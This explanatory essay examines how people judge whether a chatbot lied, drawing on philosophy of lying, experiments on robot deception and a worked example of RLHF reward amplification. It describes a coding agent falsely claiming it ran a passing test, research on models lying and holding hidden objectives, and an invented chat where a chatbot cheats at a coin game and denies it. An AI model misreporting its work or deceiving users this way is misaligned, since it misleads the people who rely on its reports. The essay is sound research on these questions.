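# When People Say a Chatbot Lied: Folk Attributions of Dishonesty and Their Effect on Human Feedback

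## What counts as a lie, and how human feedback trains a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Some of what they produce is false. People who notice a false statement may think that the chatbot lied, was careless or malfunctioned, or that the user worded the question badly. An everyday explanation of why a speaker said something false is called a *folk attribution*. It affects whether a person keeps trusting the chatbot. It may also affect the chatbot itself, because companies train their models partly on human judgments of the answers. These judgments come from users, who press a thumbs-down button or type a complaint, and from *raters*, whom companies pay to judge or compare answers. Raters usually can't see whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake, but a rater who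 thinks it was a lie may rate it lower than one who thinks it was a mistake.

### One sentence with four possible causes

A programmer asks a chatbot to repair some code and test the repair. The chatbot replies, "I ran the test and it passed," but it did not run any test.

The model may have represented the claim as false. Many chatbots now work as agents that issue commands and read the results, and the record of those commands is part of the model's input. The model may internally represent that the record contains no test and still output the claim.

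The chatbot may instead have guessed. Messages about repaired code often end with a line about passing tests. A system that learned from millions of these messages can produce that line because it fits the pattern, without representing whether any test ran.

The chatbot may instead have failed to check. In that case, it issued a command earlier in the session that looked like a test, treated that command as the test, and never went back to the record, although it could have.

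The tool may instead have returned a false result. In that case, the model sent the right command, but the testing program crashed before it began, and a faulty script returned "passed", which the model relayed.

The programmer reads the same seven words each time. Opening the command record helps a little, because it shows the faulty script and perhaps the look-alike command. But the programmer still can't tell a guess from a claim that the model represented as false, because both leave the same record.

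### The elements of a lie

In a 1981 study, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay treated the English word *lie* as a prototype category, meaning that some examples are clear and others are doubtful, much as a robin is a more obvious bird than a penguin. In the clearest cases, the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener.

Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of the three elements being present or absent. In one, a man who has eaten a cake denies it, so all three are present. In another, a child who has not studied for a mathematics test tells her mother that she is ill, and then turns out to have a fever. She meant to deceive her mother and believed her statement was false, but it was true. Readers judged whether each character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree, and Coleman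 and Kay combined the two answers into a score on a seven-point scale. They ranked the elements by comparing stories that differed in exactly two of them. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, the intention to deceive came second, and actual falsity mattered least, according to a passage by Coleman and Kay quoted on the linguistics blog hellog (2016).

The ranking has held up in several languages, though not in all. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, reviews replications with Arabic and Spanish speakers in which belief also ranked first. A Hungarian study reported intention as the main element, but Adha reanalysed its results and found that it was belief there too. In Adha's own replication, however, with 102 Indonesian speakers, factual falsity mattered more than belief. It is therefore uncertain how far English results apply to a chatbot's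 users worldwide.

Philosophers mostly agree with the English speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, that to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By this definition he lied, even though the comrade happened to be there.

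This ranking is hard to apply to a chatbot. With some effort, the programmer can establish that no test ran, which settles the least important element, but neither the reply nor the command record shows whether the most important one is present.

| What happened | Does the model represent the sentence as false? | Nearest everyday word |
|---|---|---|
| The model registers that no test ran | Yes | Lie, if it also aims to deceive |
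| The model guesses | No, but not as true either | Bullshit |
| The model relies on a command it did not look up | No | Carelessness |
| The tool returns a false "passed" | No | Honest error |

### Neighbours of lying

Someone can mislead without lying by saying something true in order to create a false belief. Coleman and Kay give the standard hard case. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him the night before. Mary does not lie by the traditional definition, because she believes what she says. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count any statement made with the intention to deceive as a lie, and by their definition she does lie. A chatbot would be in Mary's position if it replied "All existing tests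 pass" when none of them covered the repaired code.

An honest error is a false statement that the speaker does not represent as false. Such errors are easy to excuse unless they suit the speaker. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a woman whose phone shows the wrong date. She tells a friend that it is Tuesday, he mocks her for not knowing the days of the week, and she shows him the phone to stop the mockery. His false belief now serves her purpose, but she believed the same thing, and most people would say that she made a mistake.

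Carelessness is asserting something without doing the checking that the speaker could and should have done. It overlaps with honest error. In another of the 1981 stories, a nurse who has just read two patients' charts confuses them and tells the doctor that the tonsillectomy patient is there for an appendectomy. She isn't lying, because she believes what she says. But "honest mistake" sounds too kind, because the stakes were high and she could easily have checked the charts again. How much a speaker should check depends on how easy checking is and how important the answer is. A chatbot with access to the command record can check it with very little effort.

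The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in an essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer the listener away from it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether the words are true and conceals that indifference. Adha discusses a case that blurs the boundary between the two. A stranger asks when the library closes, and a local who is not sure answers flatly that it closes at ten. On Adha's reading, the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition makes this a lie. Adha also cites research in Ecuador, where people regard giving directions to an unfamiliar place as a white lie, told to avoid seeming unhelpful. The chatbot that guesses about the test is similar to the local in the library case. Calling its output bullshit captures the lack of concern for truth, but leaves open whether anything in the model conceals that lack.

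### Honest AI and truthful AI

Most of these distinctions depend on what the speaker believes, which is hard for outsiders to establish about a model. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way around this difficulty by defining truthfulness separately from honesty. It calls an AI system *honest* if it states only what it believes, *truthful* if it states only what is true, and *undeluded* if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest system with false beliefs is not truthful when it states them, like the chatbot with the faulty testing tool, which reports what it represents as true but is mistaken. The guessing chatbot is not honest in this sense, because it states something it does not believe. But it does not believe the opposite either, so it does not lie by the traditional definition.

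Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because checking it means comparing a statement with the world. Checking honesty means first deciding what a system believes, and a developer could make that difficult by building a system nobody can interpret. They also point out that if training rewards a certain falsehood and penalises dishonesty, a model can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. They see some use in honesty but doubt that enforcing it alone would be enough. Some later benchmarks score honesty separately from accuracy.

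No system can avoid every falsehood, so their proposed standard covers *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The assessment considers the information the system had, what AI of the time could understand about the subject, and the standards of the field. It deliberately ignores why the system made the statement. In the example, the model that registers the missing test, the one that guesses and the one that does not look back all commit a negligent falsehood, because they could have checked the record. The model with the faulty tool probably does not, since all the information it had indicated that the test passed. Folk attribution, by contrast, bases blame on the reason for the statement.

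Evans and colleagues also redefine "lie" for machines, as a false statement strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure to make it true. They suggest a counterfactual version, in which one varies the facts and checks whether the statement follows them or whatever benefits the speaker. For the chatbot, one would ask whether it would have written "it passed" just as readily if the test had run and failed.

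### Whether a model can lie at all

Some philosophers think "the chatbot lied" can never be literally true, because a model cannot assert anything. But in an experiment by the philosopher Markus Kneer, many ordinary speakers were willing to say that a robot had lied.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect four objections to the claim that chatbots can make assertions. The first is that asserting requires understanding one's words, and a system that has met the world only through text may not understand them. The second is that it requires a capacity for belief and intention. The third is that, on some accounts, it requires keeping track of what the listener thinks. The fourth is that a speaker must be subject to the norms of assertion, which the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn take to mean that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A thermometer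 that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to criticism but has nothing to lose, and Butlin and Viebahn see current chatbots similarly.

However, chatbots do much of what asserters do, such as defending a claim when challenged, giving reasons for it and withdrawing it when someone refutes it. Users also treat a false statement in a chatbot's short story differently from one in a factual answer, which suggests that the factual answer presents something as true. Williams and Bayne settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", modelled on how the capacity to assert develops.

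Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current language models cannot make assertions. When one person tells another something, the speaker normally cares about getting it right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Within a joint activity, someone shown this respect has a duty to return it. He argues that people owe current models no such respect, so the models cannot be showing any, and that assertion requires it. The argument depends on its premise about what people owe to models. Almotahari also grants that one could use "assertion" for a wider range of declarative speech, which would make the disagreement partly about how to define the word.

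One experiment bears on whether models understand what assertion requires. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means vouching that you believe it. Most of the models recognized that the sentence is odd and that the oddity largely disappears when the speaker is only reading a worksheet aloud. That change raised acceptance by 40 points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned first. The researchers then asked each model what it would say in a given situation and, separately, what situation a speaker of the odd sentence might be in. The answers were inconsistent, because the models attributed the sentence to speakers in situations where they would not have used it themselves. Zheng and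 colleagues conclude that models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This leaves open whether models assert, but it counts against reading "I ran the test" as a promise that the model understands itself to be making.

The other half of the dispute is whether models have beliefs, and the evidence that they do has grown stronger. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend ascribing undemanding mental states such as belief to models, but urge caution about consciousness. They argue that a model's odd failures do not refute the ascription, because people have systematic failures too.

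Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models behave as though they hold beliefs. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model behaves as though it holds a belief about a case, a single number, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 responses. For highly capable models, predictions of held-out responses scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores for weaker models were much lower. "Belief" is thus a useful description of strong models in problems of this kind, though none of the three domains involved a model's reports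 about its own actions, such as the claim about the test.

Even when a model's beliefs can be described, they may be hard to identify in a given conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a described situation as a cue to play a role. An experimenter who sees a false statement may therefore be unable to tell whether the model's belief changed, whether it was playing a role, or whether it was deliberately misleading someone. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss the view that roleplay explains model behaviour in general, with no need to ascribe mental states to the model.

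Other accounts require less of a system. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system has a minimal capacity for deception if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems with this capacity differ along five dimensions, including skill, inclination to deceive and awareness of their situation. Similarly, *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and does not require that the system literally have beliefs. Both are accounts of deception, which is broader than lying in one respect, since people can deceive without lying, as Mary did with John.

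Thormann objects that this minimal condition would count plain errors as deception. Suppose a model learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks about it, the model answers yes and links to a forum post, and the user is convinced. If the model's goal is to please users, it has produced a false belief that serves this goal, even though it only repeated what it represents as true. Hallucinations, which are plausible but invented outputs, might also count if they made chatbots look competent and users rewarded the chatbots for it. Thormann would instead reserve "strategic deception" for systems with a belief-like state that contradicts the message and a desire-like state aimed at the listener's false belief. As Thormann acknowledges, Dung offers the minimal condition as a threshold for a capacity, not as a full definition, so the two accounts conflict less than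 they seem to. Still, the objection shows that an account that leaves out the speaker's belief, the element English speakers weigh most, can fail to distinguish deception from error.

Experiments can at least test whether ignorance explains a model's false statements. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination by using questions the model can answer correctly and counting a false answer as a lie if the model had an incentive to give one. Because the experiments supplied that incentive, mainly to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they are better evidence about whether models can lie than about whether they do so in everyday use.

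*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) tested models on ordinary puzzles about who can contact whom, with no incentive to lie. One score measured a consistent bias towards a hidden objective. Another measured inconsistency between what a model stated and what it appeared to believe, judging by its answer to an easier question about the same facts. For most of the leading models tested, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder. Ignorance would explain wrong answers to hard questions, but not a model that states one thing and then answers the easier question as if it knew better. This makes some false statements hard to dismiss as innocent errors, but it does not establish an intention to deceive, since a habit picked up in training could produce the same pattern.

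### How a preference becomes a reward

After its first stage of training, a language model continues the text it is given. Companies then turn it into a chatbot, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a request with two answers and picks the better one. This choice is called a *preference rating*. The company uses many of these ratings to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. This score, called the reward, is meant to predict which answers people will prefer.

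The link between rewards and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answers A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), then

P(rater picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(the choice made).

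Finally the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty of strength β for differing too much from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model's odds of giving A instead of B equal its starting odds multiplied by exp((R(A) − R(B))/β). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices, often based on the same formula.

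Here is the programmer's request again, with invented numbers. Answer A is "I ran the test and it passed", which is false. Answer B is "I repaired the code but have not tested it", which is true. Raters who see only the two answers pick A in 70 comparisons out of 100, because it sounds like finished work. In the formula, this is a reward gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of the false answer. If the chatbot at first gives each answer half the time, training with β at 1 takes it to 70 percent A, which matches the raters. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.2, training amplifies the raters' moderate preference, and the chatbot gives the false answer about 99 percent of the time.

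Now let some raters open the command record, and suppose that those who do so pick A only 10 times in 100. With β still at 0.2, the outcome depends on how many of them look:

| Raters who open the record | Comparisons won by the false answer | Reward gap | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| One in five | 58% | 0.32 | 83% |
| One in three | 50% | 0 | 50% |
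| One in two | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

The reward model learns only which answer each rater chose. If one rater rejects the false report as a lie and another rejects it as a tool failure, the two choices are identical data. A suspicion of lying therefore affects the reward only if it changes how often raters reject the answer.

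## Whether people think a machine can lie

A rater can reject an answer as a lie only if the rater thinks machines can lie. Philosophers disagree about whether they can, but most laypeople seem to think so. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave Americans a short story about a hotel receptionist who misleads a guest. Participants called the false statement a lie just as often when the receptionist was a robot as when he was human.

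### The hotel receptionist

Ken is a receptionist at a London hotel, and Mary is his manager. He knows Mary does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to see anyone then. One Monday afternoon, a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks Mary is in her office but replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

Kneer wrote four versions of the story. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. His statement was either false, because Mary was in her office, or true by accident, because she had just gone out on errands without his knowledge. In the accidental case Ken still believed his statement was false, so his belief differed from the facts.

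Each participant read one version and judged whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, whether he did deceive the guest, whether his statement was true or false, and how much blame he deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Kneer registered the design in advance and recruited 399 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. He excluded people who failed an attention check, got the true-or-false question wrong, answered in under ten seconds or were not native English speakers, which left 333.

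The table shows how many participants answered yes. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the other two rows follow from his regression coefficients.

| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

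The gap between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read the true versions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 26-point gap in the same direction to a 4-point gap in the opposite direction.

When the statement was accidentally true, participants ascribed an intention to deceive to the robot significantly less often than to the human. Kneer suggests that this explains why they also called the robot a liar somewhat less often. However, most of the gap in ascribed intention comes from the figure for the human, which was 14 points higher than in the false version, while the figure for the robot was 7 points lower. It is unclear why a man should seem more intent on deceiving when he happens to tell the truth, so the result is weak evidence that people are especially reluctant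 to ascribe this intention to robots.

In the false versions, more people said Ken lied than said he intended to deceive. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some participants saw an "indifferent lie", one told without caring whether the listener believes it.

Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true. Kneer had reason to expect a difference between the two, because earlier experiments had found that people hold humans and machines to different moral standards. In one dilemma, participants thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

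### What the participants did not have to work out

The main limitation of the experiment is that the story stated the robot's belief, using the words "Ken thinks". Participants therefore knew that the robot believed Mary was in her office, and belief is the element of a lie that English speakers weigh most. They had to infer only the intention, and the story supplied an obvious motive. The robot also had a man's name, the pronoun "he" and the power to make decisions. Kneer's result therefore shows that people apply the concept of lying to a machine when they know what it believes, but it does not show that they read intent into an unexplained error.

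Unlike Kneer's participants, the programmer whose chatbot claims to have run a test isn't told whether the chatbot believes it did. A closer match would be a story in which the robot says the manager is out, the guest then sees her in her office, and nothing explains the discrepancy. The robot might have lied, but it might also have had an old schedule or a broken sensor. Participants might still call it a liar, but Kneer's data don't show whether they would.

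Studies that ask "Did Ken lie?" and allow only yes or no as an answer tend to find that people count an accidentally true statement as a lie, according to a literature review in *Does lying require objective falsity?* (2023). Critics argue that participants take the speaker's perspective, which inflates the number of yes answers. If the critics are right, the 75% and 64% are both too high. The objection barely affects the 92%, because the statement in those versions was actually false.

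How similarly people judge humans and robots may also depend on the job. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked people in the United States about AI systems and humans who behave deceptively in the same work roles, and found both similarities and differences.

### Whether the robot knew or "knew"

People say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that it has wishes. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people speak about robots in the same way. They recruited 614 people in the United States and analysed answers from 513. In the story, Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions a dry season makes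 the pollution severe and many people fall ill, and in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and that he wanted to. Jarvis's knowledge affected these ratings much more than the type of agent he was. The type of agent had no significant overall effect on judgments of wrongness, knowledge or desire, and only a small effect on blame.

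Participants then rated four descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind, which said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. If people ascribe knowledge to robots only figuratively, "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" should suit the robot better than the human. Participants showed no such preference. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something.

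This test is weaker than it appears. Participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed that Jarvis knew were partly repeating the story. They also rated each description separately instead of choosing between them, so someone who thinks that robots know things only in a manner of speaking could agree with all four. The test covered only knowledge. A lie also depends on what the speaker is trying to do, but participants never rated a description with "wanted" in quotation marks.

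To the researchers' surprise, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. In the versions where the robot knew of the risk, they also tended to ascribe less knowledge to it when people fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can take responsibility. They also point out that an AI system that learns from people's comments could learn to prefer riskier actions if people blame it less after real harm. The evidence that harm reduces blame is still modest, because the drop only just reached statistical significance among participants who read that the robot knew of the risk.

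### Whom people hold responsible

Someone who says that a robot deceived a customer may think that the deceiver was a person who built the robot, bought it or gave it instructions. Rosero and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, with 498 participants who each read one of three stories.

In one story, a household robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago, but tells her he will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker, Anita, carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take over.

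Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, how much they approved of it, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| Story | Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | Not sure | Average approval, from −100 to 100 | Named nobody except the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 93 of 169 (55%) | 38 | 22.7 | 132 |
| Secret filming | 117 of 161 (73%) | 32 | −74.6 | 32 |
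| Pretended soreness | 92 of 166 (55%) | 38 | −39.3 | 123 |

Like Ken, the robot in Maria's house says something it knows to be false, but only 55% of participants called its behaviour deceptive, far below Kneer's 92%. However, Rosero and colleagues asked a different question, about deception, and offered "not sure" as an answer. The robot's motive was also kind. When asked how they would justify its behaviour, 64 participants mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings. No one read about a human carer who told the same lie, so the study can't show how much the low figure has to do with the speaker being a robot.

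Of the 161 participants who read the filming story, 111 named the owner or manager of the property as deceptive too, and 16 named the programmer or creator. The researchers describe a robot in this position as a "vessel" for someone else's deception. About three quarters of participants who read the other two stories named only the robot. Among those who read about Maria, 36 named a programmer or developer.

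Some participants answered the question about justification by saying that the robot was only a programmed machine or that it could not deceive. Fourteen gave such an answer about Maria's story, 25 about the filming story and 46 about the shop story. In the shop story, 62% of the people who mentioned programming did not name anyone else, such as the programmer, as deceptive.

Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differ in many other ways. In the filming story, for example, readers can easily imagine what the owner would gain from the recordings, while nobody profits in the same way from the lie to Maria. The contrast between the stories may therefore depend more on who benefits than on the type of deception. If so, people might accuse the company when a chatbot's falsehood serves the company, for instance by hiding a fault in its product, and accuse the chatbot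 otherwise, but the study did not test this.

### From robots to chatbots

Kneer's participants judged an imaginary robot at a reception desk, before ChatGPT existed. No published experiment appears to have repeated the study with a chatbot. In the closest work, *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about deceptive output from ChatGPT. They borrow the term "banal deception" for any false, inaccurate or misleading information from a language model. This definition counts honest errors as deception, so the study doesn't show whether people think ChatGPT lies.

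A European project called NIHAI, which Kneer leads, may fill part of the gap. The University of Graz's page *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes a plan to study what people in several languages and cultures expect from a conversation with an AI system, how they react when it breaks the rules, and whether their reaction depends on how much of a mind they project onto it. A progress summary by a research funder, HERA's *NIHAI*, lists four papers so far, none of which tests whether people think a chatbot can lie. One found that people hold AI systems and humans to different moral standards. When fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, participants favoured fairness more often for an AI system than for a human. The studies that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and humans are still in preparation.

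A norm of assertion is a rule about when it is acceptable to state something as fact. Williams and Bayne list the main candidates: a speaker may assert only what she knows, only what she believes, only what she has good grounds for, or only what is true. The chatbot that reported a passed test because a faulty script returned "passed" had good grounds for its false statement. It broke the rule if assertions must be true, but did nothing wrong if good grounds are enough.

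Researchers have not settled which rule people apply even to each other's assertions. Kneer tested philosophers' theories empirically in *The norm of assertion* (2018). *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* defends the view that assertions should be true against studies that had cast doubt on it. In one of its two experiments, changing only whether a statement was true affected whether people thought the speaker was justified. If people judge chatbots this way, a false answer will seem less justified than it was, and an honest error may look like carelessness. Researchers comparing chatbots with humans need to measure this effect for both, or they may mistake a general habit for an attitude to machines.

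### Literal belief or a convenient way of speaking

People who say that a robot lied may believe that it meant to deceive, or they may just find "lied" the most convenient word. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. A driver who says that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes can predict what it will do next without knowing how it works or believing that it has desires.

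Stuart and Kneer describe two ways this practice could lead people to blame machines. People may use mental language without reflection, in which case they should drop it once they think about it. Or the practice may lead them to believe, on reflection, that the machine has knowledge and desires. Stuart and Kneer favour the second explanation because their participants did not switch to the more cautious descriptions.

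Some other findings also suggest that people mean it literally when they attribute mental states to machines. When Kneer and Mikalonytė asked people about a painting made by an AI system, participants were willing to call it art, but not to say that the system wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. If talk of a machine's beliefs and wants were only a convenient habit, people should have used it here too. In a study by Voiklis and colleagues, participants justified their blame of robots and of humans in the same way, by referring to the agent's thoughts, intentions and ability to choose. In research including *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), the more participants blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. That would be odd if "the robot is to blame" were shorthand for "the company is to blame".

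Other findings suggest that saying a machine lied is a convenient way of speaking. In standard psychological tests, Banks found that people ascribed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when she asked them directly whether a robot had a mind, about 60% said no. De Graaf and Malle found that people explain the behaviour of robots and humans in similar terms, but less often mention wants or needs when explaining a robot's. People also use the word "blame" loosely, as when they blame a traffic jam for making them late.

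The experiments may encourage people to use words loosely. A person who reads "Ken thinks" in a story about a robot may go along with it, as readers of a fable accept that a fox is proud. The NIHAI researchers have a paper under review that applies a related idea, fictionalism, to simulated assertions. Fictionalism is the view that some ways of talking are useful even though they are not literally true.

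Almotahari considers a suggestion that falls between the two readings, that a chatbot without full intentions makes "quasi-assertions", which might still pass on knowledge much as assertions do. A passenger who hears a gate change over an airport loudspeaker learns the same thing whether a person or a computer made the announcement. By analogy, a "quasi-lie" would be a false statement that does what a lie does without a full intention behind it. People who call a chatbot a liar may have something like this in mind. But it is hard to say what a lie does that an error does not. If any convincing falsehood counts, the tool failure in the programmer's example is also a quasi-lie.

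The experiments give modest support to the view that people literally attribute knowledge to machines, at least when a story has already described the machine as knowing something. It is much less certain that they literally attribute an intention to deceive, because Kneer asked only for a yes or a no. He argues that whether robots really have intentions makes little practical difference, since people's own ideas about minds determine how they treat robots. Similarly, a rater who uses "lied" loosely can reject an answer as firmly as one who means it literally.

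However, the two raters should react differently to an explanation. Suppose both accuse the chatbot of lying about the test, then learn that a faulty script returned "passed". The rater who believed the chatbot meant to deceive has a reason to withdraw the accusation, but the rater who calls any blatant falsehood a lie does not, because the statement is still false.

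## How people explain a chatbot's false answers

Kneer's participants learned what the robot believed from the story, but a chatbot's users see only the false answer and have to guess at the cause. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, users' theories about what the model intended shaped whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented chats in which a chatbot misbehaves. Their comments cover a wide range of explanations:

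| Explanation | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Lie or other deliberate deception | It "kind of sounds like it's gaslighting the user" |
| Carelessness | The chatbot left out a check on whether its details were right |
| Malfunction | The chatbot has "gone haywire" |
| The nature of text prediction | The chatbot predicts which text fits best "rather than verifying facts" |
| The developer's fault | "It's a problem with the programmer" |
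| The user's fault | The person "did not give clear parameters" |

These explanations are compatible. Someone can think that a chatbot only predicts text and still blame the company for selling it as a source of facts.

### A hotel inside a volcano

In the chat that Banks wrote to represent dishonesty, a person asks for help planning a holiday in Hawaii. The chatbot enthusiastically recommends a hotel inside a volcano and beaches with rainbow-coloured sand. It also describes a rare species of flying dog that brings gifts to people whose smell it likes.

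Fifteen of the 28 interviewees called the chatbot's behaviour bad. Four called it good, because they hadn't noticed that the chatbot was making things up and found it creative and helpful. The other nine had mixed views. Some thought the chat was funny, or harmless because the person in it seemed to know the chatbot was making things up.

Banks then counted how often interviewees mentioned each kind of fault. They mentioned untruth without intent 19 times and deception 7 times. They also mentioned consequences, such as danger or wasted money, 14 times, and poor performance 10 times.

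These counts of mentions make the two groups look more separate than they were. Banks's list of who made each kind of comment shows that eleven people spoke of untruth without intent and five spoke of deception, and all five were among the eleven. So nobody explained the holiday chat by deception alone. The same person could call the falsehoods a hallucination at one moment and something like a lie at another. Part of this overlap may come from the coding, which one analyst did alone. Banks counted "making up" as language that suggests intent, but people also use it for errors they consider innocent.

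The chatbot's claims were probably too absurd to seem like lies. On the traditional definition, a liar intends the listener to believe the false statement, and someone trying to mislead a tourist would not make up a flying dog. The chatbot also had nothing to gain. Banks asked the interviewees to treat the chats as real, but they knew the chats were invented. The counts therefore show how people explain obvious nonsense. An invented hotel with an ordinary name and a believable price might have drawn more accusations of lying, because someone could have believed it and booked a flight.

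In another of the seven chats, the chatbot has a motive to deceive. It offers the user a coin-tossing game in which the user gets another answer if they win and donates to an AI welfare charity if they lose. The chatbot wins three times in a row and denies cheating. Here 20 of the 28 interviewees saw bad behaviour, and 13 of them spoke of trickery, manipulation or cheating. The same interviewees were thus much readier to see deception when the chatbot stood to gain. This is only suggestive, since people are more likely to suspect cheating in a rigged game than in holiday advice.

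Interviewees blamed humans in all seven chats. When Banks asked about bad behaviour by AI in general, 17 people brought up how humans misuse it, and one said, "That's a people problem." Experienced users often blamed the person in the chat for a vague request. Others blamed the programmer, reasoning that a program does only what someone built it to do. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, people's views on who was responsible for ChatGPT's misleading output depended partly on their education and on how often they thought they saw it.

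The sample was small, and it leaned liberal because conservatives were less likely to accept the invitation. The responses show which explanations people give, but the proportions may not hold for chatbot users in general.

### Students' theories of hallucination

People with technical training might explain false answers differently. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) used open questions to ask 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2025 what examples of hallucination they could give, how they recognised it, and whether they knew why it happens.

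Fifty-two students tried to answer the question about causes. Most pointed to the way language models generate text. Over 40% of the comments in this group mentioned statistical prediction of the next word. Other students thought a model has to produce something whenever a user asks, and one believed that it answers "just for the sake of giving me an answer". Some said nothing in the system checks the facts. Twenty comments blamed the training data, half of them citing gaps in it, and fewer blamed unclear prompts.

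Some students mistakenly thought that a language model looks up answers in an internal database and invents something when it finds nothing. Shoufan and Esmaeil call this the search-engine model. It makes an ordinary hallucination look more dishonest than it need be, because it implies that the system detects its own failure and then covers it up, as a lying librarian might make up a title after finding no such book in the catalogue. A language model that produces a likely-looking title without any such search may never have represented the title as false.

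Other students said that models can't think or don't understand their own words, which would mean that they can't lie. This theory is also too simple, since *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* reports inconsistent answers from models.

Few students described anything like carelessness. Those who noticed that models do not check facts mostly treated models as unable to check them, and a speaker is careless only if it could have checked. That excuse is weaker for a chatbot that can search the web or reread the record of commands it has run.

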